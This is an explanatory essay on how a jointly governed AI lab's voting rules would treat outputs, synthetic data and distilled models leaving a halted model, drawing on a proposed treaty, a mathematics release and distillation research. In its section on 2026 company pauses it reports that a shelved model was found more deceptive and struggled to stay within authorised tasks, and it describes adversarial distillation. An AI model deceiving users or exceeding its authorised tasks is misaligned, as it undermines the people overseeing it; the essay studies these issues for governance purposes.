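# Model outputs, synthetic data and distilled models: when does sending them out of a paused AI lab count as deployment?

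## Two votes in a joint AI lab, and why the label on a transfer matters

A joint AI lab is one that several states own and govern together under an agreement. They pool money, computers and researchers, and they vote on what the lab may do. Europe has the beginnings of one in the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit lab that practises open science and starts with more than €1 billion. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

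Such a lab mainly makes models, which are computer programs that get their behaviour from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. The developer can keep the weights private or let anyone download them, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that nobody can recall them after a release. A model's outputs are what it produces when someone runs it, such as text, code, designs, proofs or scores. Outputs are ordinary files, so someone who receives a model's proof of a theorem cannot use it to get another proof from the model.

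The states that govern a joint lab make two kinds of decisions about a model. A halt stops its training or use until a further decision. A deployment vote permits its use outside the lab and usually requires a supermajority, such as two thirds. A model is unreleased if the lab has halted it or has not yet approved it for outside use.

Designers tend to make halting easy and deployment hard, because a lab that halts a safe model loses time but can start again, while a lab that deploys a dangerous one may be unable to undo the harm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes detailed procedures based on this asymmetry, though for a project that the US government would run alone. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could stop a training run at once, through one designated colleague. Longer pauses would need approval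 from more senior people, and a board would make the final decision. Toyota's factories similarly let anyone on the production line stop it by pulling a cord.

Moving forward would be much harder. At several checkpoints, including before training began and before staff used the model inside the project, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions and supermajorities for potentially irreversible ones, including resuming training after a pause. The draft treaty behind the *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, a US institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, is similar in that a technical body may pause a large training run, but starting one requires approval from both American and Chinese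 inspectors.

If a halt is easy to trigger, a saboteur or a very nervous employee could also stop the work again and again. Hastings-Woodhouse considers allowing staff only to request a pause, but thinks that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would contain much of the problem. In a joint lab, the saboteur might be a member state with a rival project at home, which is a reason to expect members to bargain hard over who may halt the work and for how long.

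All of this assumes that people can tell when a model has left the lab. That is fairly simple when the weights leave, but a model's abilities can also leave while its weights stay inside. The lab can send out finished work and answers, such as a drug design, a piece of software or a reply to a customer's question. It can send out synthetic data, meaning model outputs collected to train another model. Or it can send out a distilled model, a new and usually smaller model (the student) that the lab has trained to reproduce the behaviour of the original (the teacher).

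Outsiders can attempt distillation themselves if they can query the teacher model enough times. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines an "adversarial distillation attack" as an attempt to copy a model's knowledge or behaviour by querying it repeatedly.

### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from January, proposes a US-led joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposal is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network in the 1960s. The note is explicitly a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. A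 footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, adds that the author has since become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. The proposal is still specific enough to calculate with, and its numbers show how an undefined word can affect the way a voting rule works.

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow equity. The US would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", chiefly those that have agreed not to train the most powerful models on their own. Countries and companies that join later could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do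 the development.

Most decisions need a simple majority. In the draft treaty at the end of the note, Forethought lists nine kinds of major decision that need two thirds:

- which company gets the development contract
- limits on the written principles that the AI has to follow
- "when to deploy a model"
- "when to release the weights of a model"
- whether to pass intellectual property rights to a private company
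- whether to refuse a willing new member
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the list is deliberately short so that other countries have real influence over a few decisions while the US runs the rest from day to day. It argues that this makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy. An ally therefore has power only over what the wording of those nine items covers.

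Halting a model is not one of the decisions that need a supermajority, so by default a simple majority can do it. There are two possible exceptions. A halt that punishes a broken promise might count as enforcement, which would need a two-thirds vote. The project's "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that ties further development to safeguards, could also order some halts in advance, and a supermajority would have to agree on that policy.

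How far the US can go alone depends on which equity votes, and the note leaves room for several readings.

| Equity that votes | Points that vote | US share of the vote | Points the US needs from others to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing, with countries buying the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | none |
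| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | none |

If all 100 points are cast, the US can pass any ordinary decision by itself with its 52, but it is nearly 15 short of the threshold for a deployment. The other eight founders together hold 15, which would bring the total to 67, a third of a point above that threshold. If one founder with an average holding (a little under two points) refuses, the US has to find votes among the later buyers or the countries in good standing.

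The US's 52 points are at least two thirds of the vote if the total is 78 points or fewer. If only equity that someone holds counts, the total is at most 77 when the project opens, before anyone has bought into the 23%. The US would then start with two thirds, and the stricter vote would constrain only its allies. Sales to companies would not change this, because companies do not vote. Sales to countries would bring the US below two thirds after about the first point.

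It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The note ties votes to equity, which suggests that it does. But the note also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and it reserves seats on the board of governors for countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the 10% carries no votes, the US keeps two thirds of the votes until other countries have bought more than 11 of the 23 percentage points on sale.

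Forethought's summary of the plan includes a safeguard that would hold in every row of the table. A major decision needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. With nine founders that means six, so the US would need five others to agree, whatever its share of the votes. The draft treaty text leaves out this condition. If negotiators adopted that text unchanged and holders of only 77 points voted, the US could deploy any model it liked.

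The original Intelsat had a stronger rule. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the interim agreements of 1964 gave the US about 60% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few subjects, including budgets and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. The founders counted allied votes separately, so the US could not reach the threshold alone, whatever the total. Intelsat's boundary was also easier to police, since everyone can see whether a satellite has been launched.

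The figures from here on assume that all 100 points are cast and that a deployment needs two thirds of them. Under this reading, the US needs the most support from others, so the deployment vote has its best chance of working.

### What the missing definition decides

Even on that reading, only the US can easily halt a model, because it has 52 votes and the other members together have 48. For the allies, Forethought suggests putting kill switches in the project's data centres and giving the leaders of every founding member access to them, to stop the US from seizing the project once AGI exists. A kill switch shuts down everything running in a data centre, so it is a poor tool for objecting to one model. The author also doubts that the US would accept this arrangement, and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a share of the chips and may destroy its own share. The draft treaty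 text contains neither version.

Forethought does not define "deploy". The draft treaty defines AGI and provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when a system meets that definition, but it provides no such committee for deployment.

Suppose the lab halts a model after tests show that it can help design dangerous pathogens. The US government then asks for a small distilled model, trained on the halted model's answers to chemistry questions, for use in its own agencies. The same file could be approved or blocked depending on how the transfer is classified. If sending it out counts as deploying a model, the motion needs 66.7 points and the US has 52. If it counts as routine research cooperation, the motion passes 52 to 48 even with every other country opposed.

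A student is itself a model, so using it outside the lab seems to count as deploying a model in the plain sense. But the draft treaty leaves every decision not on the list to a simple majority, and that includes deciding whether a given transfer belongs on the list. So the 52% holder could rule that a transfer is not a deployment and then approve it as an ordinary matter, unless the other members got the ruling treated as a disguised amendment or a question of enforcement, both of which need two thirds.

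Other items on the list would cover some transfers. Publishing a student's weights would be a release of "the weights of a model", whether or not it counts as deployment. The project owns the intellectual property in all its work, so signing over the rights in a dataset to a private company would also need a two-thirds vote. Neither item clearly covers giving a student to a single government agency, or lending out a dataset while keeping the rights.

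The plain reading doesn't settle the case of synthetic data, because the lab sends out a file of text and no model leaves. The recipient then trains a student model on that text outside the joint lab. Members would need the project's approval only for training runs above 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of computing used in training), and a small student can stay far below that. In that case, the other members' last chance to vote is on sending the file, which is an ordinary decision under the narrow reading.

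Forethought also proposes a technical lock. The project would encrypt the weights and split the key among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. A footnote suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveal nothing. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the lock would mathematically enforce the condition that the treaty text omits. It would protect the weights, which a thief would want most, but not a dataset that the model wrote while running with everyone's permission. It also wouldn't protect a student model trained on that dataset, unless the founders locked the student's weights as well.

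Forethought's proposal can't close these gaps by counting everything a model produces as a deployment when it leaves, because Forethought wants some outputs to leave. Countries in good standing would be able to trade for new products developed by AI and buy access to the models that the project chooses to open up. These benefits, with a share of the profits, are the incentive for a country outside the project to give up training powerful models of its own. The offer would be worth much less if every product needed a two-thirds vote. But some products can also serve as training data. One buyer might look up answers in a file of a million worked chemistry solutions, while another might train a model on it.

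## Finished work and answers from an unreleased model

Outputs alone can leave a lab in three forms. The lab may send out a finished item it has chosen, such as a proof, a software patch or a drug design. It may run an answering service, where outsiders put their own questions to the model. Or it may hand over a bulk archive of outputs, like the file of a million chemistry solutions. The same page of text could come from any of the three, but each form puts the recipient in a different position.

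| | Finished item | Answering service | Bulk archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question? | The lab | The outsider, within the lab's filters | The lab, or whoever orders the archive |
| Can the recipient ask again? | No | Yes, until the lab closes the service | No, but the answer may already be in the file |
| Can the recipient check the result? | Quickly for many proofs, slowly for a drug | Depends on the question | Usually only by sampling |
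| Can the lab recall it? | No, once someone has a copy | It can end access but cannot take back answers | No, once someone has a copy |

How well checking a model's outputs protects people depends on why the lab halted the model. If tests showed that the model deceives its users, a proof that a computer can verify is still safe to accept, because the verification doesn't rely on the model's honesty. A software patch is riskier, because tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, and a drug design remains unproven until it has gone through laboratory work and clinical trials. But if the lab halted the model because it can help design pathogens, checking gives no protection, since a correct answer does more harm than a wrong one.

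### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in a public repository, all of it work from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

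OpenAI chose the problems and gave the model about 4,000, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). The model produced results on about 9% of them, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or one for every 17 problems posed.

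Readers of the papers cannot ask the model about a new problem, and they learned little about how it solved the others. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. It didn't publish the reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders could tell almost nothing about the procedure, the failure rate or how well the method would work outside mathematics. The repository does give a rough failure rate, but the rest of the complaint is a fair objection to the release as science. For the purposes of a voting rule, though, the secrecy is reassuring, because readers who can't see how the model works have received less of its ability.

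Recipients can check many of the results without help from OpenAI. A large share of the papers come with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can verify every step. A reader then needs to understand only the statement of the theorem, which may be short. The statement of one of the main results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long.

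Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains what such a check involves. Around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, and Leech and colleagues counted complete certificates for 42%. A reader first has to check that the code contains the same theorem as the paper. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not contain the main theorem. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, comes with code for one of its corollaries, a lesser but still impressive result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem.

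A small slip can also make a statement false. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but reject any attempted proof. Other statements take far longer to read. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, by the company Axiom, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would have to go through.

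Even a proof can arrive as a program that the recipient has to run. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. But a recipient can arrange the sandbox and the larger machine alone, and the model that wrote the proof can stay switched off.

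Withdrawing manuscripts was a poor way to recall them. On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had spoiled an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. Its policy is to keep every earlier version public. This is good scholarly practice because readers can follow what changed, but it also means that a withdrawal only warns readers that a paper is wrong. If one of the manuscripts had contained something dangerous, withdrawing it would have drawn attention to the danger, and anyone who had downloaded the file would still have it.

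### Whether a published proof passes on any ability

OpenAI doesn't treat the publication of the 722 papers as releasing or deploying the model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement that accompanied the papers, it says it is "working to responsibly release the model that produced these results". In its September post, it had said it was still working through wider deployment of these mathematical abilities.

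Many mathematicians see the same distinction between finished work and access to the model, and they are unhappy about it. OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, AGMAI asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, and warned of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". In a post on the guidelines, the mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) took the group to mean that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to the models. A week later, mathematicians received hundreds of finished proofs free of charge. They would have had less to complain about if proofs were nearly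 as good as access.

Still, people can reuse the ideas in a proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all of them could do new things with those ideas, some of practical value. This has already begun. Leech and colleagues point to a follow-up to the result on the zeta function, and four other papers in the release cite it.

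So a finished item can pass on some ability, but only to someone who studies it, and that ability is limited to what the person can do with its ideas. Aaronson mentions a faster route, in which AI models also do the understanding and applying. A joint lab that publishes a proof should therefore expect other people's models to read it.

### Cryptographic findings that two companies kept back

The mathematics release was an easy case in one respect, because hardly anyone would be harmed if strangers read the papers. Findings about the cryptography that protects the internet could do more harm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses that researchers at both companies had found separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, they are not an immediate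 threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

The companies reported the findings promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. The public got a warning and some advice. The government announced on 2 December that organisations should move to the post-quantum standards. The companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

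The government thus received a report of the weaknesses, while everyone else learned only that they exist and what to do about them. Even the public version helps a hostile researcher a little, since it is easier to look for something you know is there. The companies answer that other labs are advancing too and could make similar discoveries, so an early warning mainly helps defenders. That argument supports publishing the warning but not the methods, which the companies haven't published.

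In the table's terms, a report of this kind is a finished item, because the lab chose the question and the recipient cannot use the report to make the model find something else. Yet it could do far more damage than 722 papers in pure mathematics. A rule that lets out all finished items because they give the recipient no continuing ability would let this one out too. The companies guarded against both dangers by restricting access to the findings and by strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models, which is still under way, so that they will not help anyone develop new attacks.

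Suppose a joint lab with Forethought's voting rules made such a discovery. If every output counted as a deployment, even a warning to the public would need two thirds of the votes. Members with just over a third could delay it, perhaps because one of them wanted to exploit the weakness first. If no output counted, the US could use its 52 points to send the full findings to its own agencies while its allies received only the advice to upgrade. Both rules are unacceptable because they ignore who receives the finding. Members might agree in advance to send urgent warnings to every member government at the same time, and keep the two-thirds vote for releasing the methods.

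### What the company pauses of 2026 let out

Private companies have no deployment votes, but in 2026 two of them held models back while continuing their other work. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

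Eight days later OpenAI published the mathematics manuscripts. The announcement refers only to an "internal frontier model", so it is unclear whether this was the shelved model, a related model or a separate one. Which model it was hardly matters for the mathematics, at least in the papers with complete Lean proofs. But a joint lab would have to identify the model, because its members would want to know whether a halt on a model also stops the publication of work the model has already done. A halt that covers only training and use would still allow the lab to release that work.

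Anthropic announced voluntary limits on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but it is continuing smaller-scale research.

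The most unusual limit applies inside the company, where Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" in the first 14 days after training it. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems at a growing pace. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues on the group's behalf for pausing AI research and development altogether as soon as possible.

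Whatever its length, the wait limits what a model contributes to its successor inside the lab. A deployment vote would not limit that contribution, because it applies only when something leaves the lab. Generating training data for the next model would presumably count as capabilities research, so Anthropic could not use the new model for it during the 14 days. But the company could still use the model for other work in that period, such as writing software or testing safety measures, and keep the files. The wording of the promise leaves it unclear whether the company could use those files for capabilities research from day 15.

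It is harder to establish whether companies train later models on the outputs of the ones they hold back. Neither OpenAI's announcement of the mathematics results nor the joint statement on cryptography addresses this. Marcus speculates that OpenAI's mathematical success may have come from synthetic data in a field where a computer can check the answers, but he offers no evidence. A joint lab could remove the doubt by recording which model produced each file and requiring a decision before anyone trains on it.

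Anthropic had already released a model only in part, and access depended on the user and the subject. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), presents two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

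This would be awkward for a rule that requires a vote on "when to deploy a model". Suppose the members of a joint lab approved a service with strong filters by a two-thirds vote. If a simple majority could later relax the filters, it could create a service that would not have passed the first vote. The members would need to approve the service together with its filters and its list of eligible users, and hold another two-thirds vote before anyone loosened either.

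### How close a service comes to holding the model

An answering service gives outsiders most of what they would want from the weights. They can ask the model about their own problems as often as they like, and follow up when an answer is unclear. Most people who use an AI model have never had its weights and don't miss them. A government or company could also afford such a service. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's mathematical results took between $100 and $1,000 of computing.

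By running the model as a service, the lab keeps some control that it would lose by handing over the weights. It can refuse questions, record who asks what and cut off a user who seems to be planning an attack. Someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model in secret for years. These are good reasons to treat releasing the weights as more serious, but a service still carries substantial risks. The controls work only if the lab recognises a dangerous question when it arrives, and closing the service cannot take back the answers that users have saved. A persistent user can also save enough answers to train a model that imitates the original.

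The line between finished items and a service is harder to draw. Suppose a joint lab runs no public service, but its staff accept problems from member governments, run the unreleased model on them and send back the solutions. Each reply looks like a finished item, and the lab could truthfully say that the model never left the building and that no outsider typed anything into it. But the governments choose the problems and can keep sending more. If one ministry sent a problem every day for a year, and the success rate matched that on OpenAI's 4,000 problems, the ministry would receive about 34 results.

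That is still a service, though a slow one. Under Forethought's rules, the US could approve it with its own 52 points if members treated each reply as a routine product. It is therefore more useful to ask who chose the question than what the file looks like. A government could still get round this test by informally suggesting topics to the lab's managers, so members would need to see who proposed the problems the lab works on. OpenAI's release would pass easily, since the company chose the problems itself and published the results to everyone at once.

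A bulk archive falls between the two. The recipient cannot ask anything new, but a million answers in a narrow field probably include the one they need. In chemistry, for example, such a file could replace much of what a service provides, and the lab would never learn which answers the recipient looked up. The answers are also checked less thoroughly. If the recipient tested 1,000 of the million and found 20 mistakes, the whole file would probably contain around 20,000, and the recipient would not know where the rest were. The lab could filter the file only once, before it left, and would have to guess which entries were dangerous, alone or in combination.

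OpenAI's 722 papers are also an archive, though one small enough for a determined group of specialists to read. Anyone can download all of them. The Lean proofs would be especially convenient for training another model, because a computer can check whether each one is correct.

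## Synthetic data: how outputs become training material

A file of model outputs becomes synthetic data as soon as someone trains a model on it, even if the file itself doesn't change. How much that model, the student, gains depends on which questions the teacher model answered, how much of the teacher's reasoning is in the file, and what the student could already do.

### From prompts to a trained student

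To train a student that is good at chemistry, for example, a developer first collects prompts, which are questions or tasks for the teacher. The teacher answers each one, often several times. The developer checks the answers against known results or has a model grade them, discards the bad ones, and trains the student on the rest. A program goes through these answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to choose the teacher's next token. Engineers call this fine-tuning because the student has already been through pretraining and the new data only adjusts the result.

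Cheung (2026) describes a small example in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a review of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. Researchers at Xidian University had OpenAI's InstructGPT answer each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by hand. They reported that training their own model on the resulting answers greatly improved it.

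A file for this kind of training now holds around a million prompts with high-quality answers, according to *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and worked on the research institute Ai2's fully open Olmo models. Getting the prompts is often the hardest part, because a useful prompt has to be slightly too hard for the student model and the developer needs a way to check the answer.

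AI developers routinely train models on the outputs of other models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), Lambert calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026) reports that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

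Lambert also writes that the leading labs keep internal-only models for generating synthetic data. In a joint lab, a model that the members never approved for outside use could likewise generate much of the training data for the next model, which they did approve. Some of the unapproved model's abilities would then reach the public.

The route from teacher to student can have several stages. In Lambert's example, a developer uses a GPT model to write a first batch of data, trains a small model on it to turn PDF files into clean text, converts a huge number of documents with that small model, and trains a new model on the resulting text. It is hard to say whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT. It learned almost entirely from the documents, so it probably gained little ability from GPT.

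### Traces, grades and practice tasks

Suppose a teacher model solves a competition problem whose answer is 204. A training example with only the problem and the answer gives the student model almost nothing to learn from, since the easiest way to predict "204" is to memorise it. The teacher's reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens, and the student learns to predict each one. Most follow from the earlier tokens by a small step that the student can manage. The trace also shows when the teacher dropped a bad approach and how it checked its work. A student that learns those habits can apply them to problems outside the training data.

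Hsieh, Li, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step*, tested the effect with much shorter explanations. They trained a student model with 770 million weights on a teacher's answers and its reasons. On one benchmark, the student trained on 80% of the available data and beat PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights that had seen only a few worked examples. The same student struggled to match PaLM when trained on all of the data without the reasons.

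Companies that sell access to reasoning models usually hide the full reasoning trace and show a summary or only the answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes traces as a prime target for outsiders who want to copy a model. According to Lambert, data without traces is very hard to train on. An outsider can ask a model to explain a finished answer step by step, but the explanation may not match the reasoning that produced the answer.

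A teacher model can also help train a student by scoring its work instead of writing examples for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. A simple program can score a Lean proof or software with good tests, but not a research plan or a medical explanation, so developers often give a strong model a list of criteria and have it score the attempts. The teacher may return only a number for each attempt, but those numbers determine what the student learns. Written reasons for the scores contain more information, because they show what the teacher looks for and how it finds mistakes.

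The teacher can also write the practice tasks. A file of 50,000 programming tasks, each with a program that checks the solution, could save a developer months of work even if it contained none of the teacher's solutions, because good tasks are scarce. If a joint lab's rule on synthetic data covered only a model's "answers", a member could send out grades and tasks without a vote.

### Measuring what the student gains

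Researchers often express the effect of distillation as the share of the gap closed. The gap is the distance between teacher and student before training, and the share is the part of that distance the student has covered afterwards:

(student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If a student's score rises from 40 to 64 and its teacher scores 80, the student has closed 24 points of a 40-point gap, or 60%. This share is negative if the student gets worse and above 100% if it overtakes its teacher.

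The figure can mislead. If the teacher leads by only two points, one lucky answer can change the share a great deal. A student can also close most of the gap on one test and hardly any on another. The share doesn't account for models the recipient could already get. If a model that anyone can download scores 70, a student at 64 gives its owner nothing new on that test, however much of the gap it closed. A joint lab would need to measure and compare the final scores of the student and the best model already available outside.

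### From a thousand examples to a million

In early 2025 several groups found that surprisingly little data could turn an ordinary model into one that reasons step by step. The clearest experiment is *s1* (2025), by Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues. They collected about 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, and chose 1,000 of them for quality, difficulty and variety. They used these to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

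| Training data | Problems solved, out of 30 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0% |
| 1,000 questions picked at random | 11 | 30% |
| 1,000 carefully chosen questions | 15 | 70% |
| All 59,000 questions | 16 | 80% |
| The 1,000 chosen questions, with longer thinking forced at test time | 17 | 90% |
| Teacher | 18 | 100% |

Choosing the questions well more than doubled the gain, while adding another 58,000 questions led to only one more solved problem. The gap is only ten problems, so each problem is 10% of it, and the small differences in the table mean little. The difference between 11 and 15 is stronger evidence, though it comes from one test.

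Training on the 1,000 questions took about seven hours of work by a single H100, a common AI chip. At the chip's top speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, that is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Forethought's proposed approval threshold, 10^27 FLOP, is 40 million times as high.

*LIMO* (2025), by Ye, Huang, Xiao and colleagues, went a little further, with 817 worked problems and the same student model, which scored 63.3% on the AIME after training. The team then trained an older Alibaba model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same file, and it scored 9.2%. The difference therefore came from the student models. The newer one had probably been trained on far more mathematics beforehand, and the 817 examples mostly taught it to reason at greater length with what it already knew. A small file can bring out an existing ability but can add little knowledge.

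DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used far more data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training six smaller students on about 800,000 examples written largely by the lab's reasoning model R1, which scores 79.8% on the AIME. The students built from Alibaba's models scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight model with extensive reinforcement learning and no traces from a teacher, and it reached only 47.0%. Training on R1's traces therefore produced a score 25.6 points higher than reinforcement learning alone, at least with the amount of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used.

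The 32-billion-weight student closed about 86% of its gap to R1 on the AIME and about 58% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. These shares use the scores that *s1* reports for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting point, and they are approximate because DeepSeek started from a slightly different version of the model. The lower share in science makes sense, because a student can learn a way of working from traces more easily than facts the traces never mention.

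Larger and more systematic datasets soon replaced these. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten, Keh and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, and produced one with 1.2 million examples. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 53% on the 2025 AIME and outperformed DeepSeek's student of the same size across a range of tests. Their teacher was QwQ-32B, a model far smaller than R1.

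Lambert's account of practice in 2026 suggests that fine-tuning on even a million of a teacher's outputs is now only the first step, followed by more generated data, more filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes a stronger model's outputs as a fantastic starting point for reasoning, but not the main reason that Chinese labs progress. The early results still show how quickly a capable student can pick up a way of reasoning, but a developer who wants a leading model has most of the work left to do after that.

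### Where transfer is weak

Two years before *s1*, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reported less success with open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these students nearly as good as ChatGPT because they had picked up its confident, well-organised style. But in more targeted tests, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training data did not cover heavily. Later students did better partly because they were stronger to begin with and partly because their teachers' traces included the reasoning steps.

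Lambert reports that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams had great difficulty updating their methods to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often taught best. Training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse. One likely reason is that a much stronger model skips steps the student needs to see.

Reinforcement learning also limits what a recipient can do with a file of outputs. The student model has to practise on its own attempts, not another model's, and generating them takes most of the computing. A recipient with an excellent file but few chips can therefore get through the first stage of training quickly and then stall. In a joint lab, a file that is very useful to a member with its own large computing centre may be of little use to one without.

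Safeguards also transfer poorly. If a file contains only useful answers, the student model gets no examples of refusing a dangerous request. OpenAI made this point in its February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, according to the Taipei Times (2026), and Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have said much the same. All three have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the argument follows from how the training works. Some other traits do transfer, even through data that seems unrelated to them. Researchers have also found that a stronger model's harmless-looking outputs can raise a weaker model's dangerous abilities, so a lab cannot rely on removing only the dangerous entries from a file.

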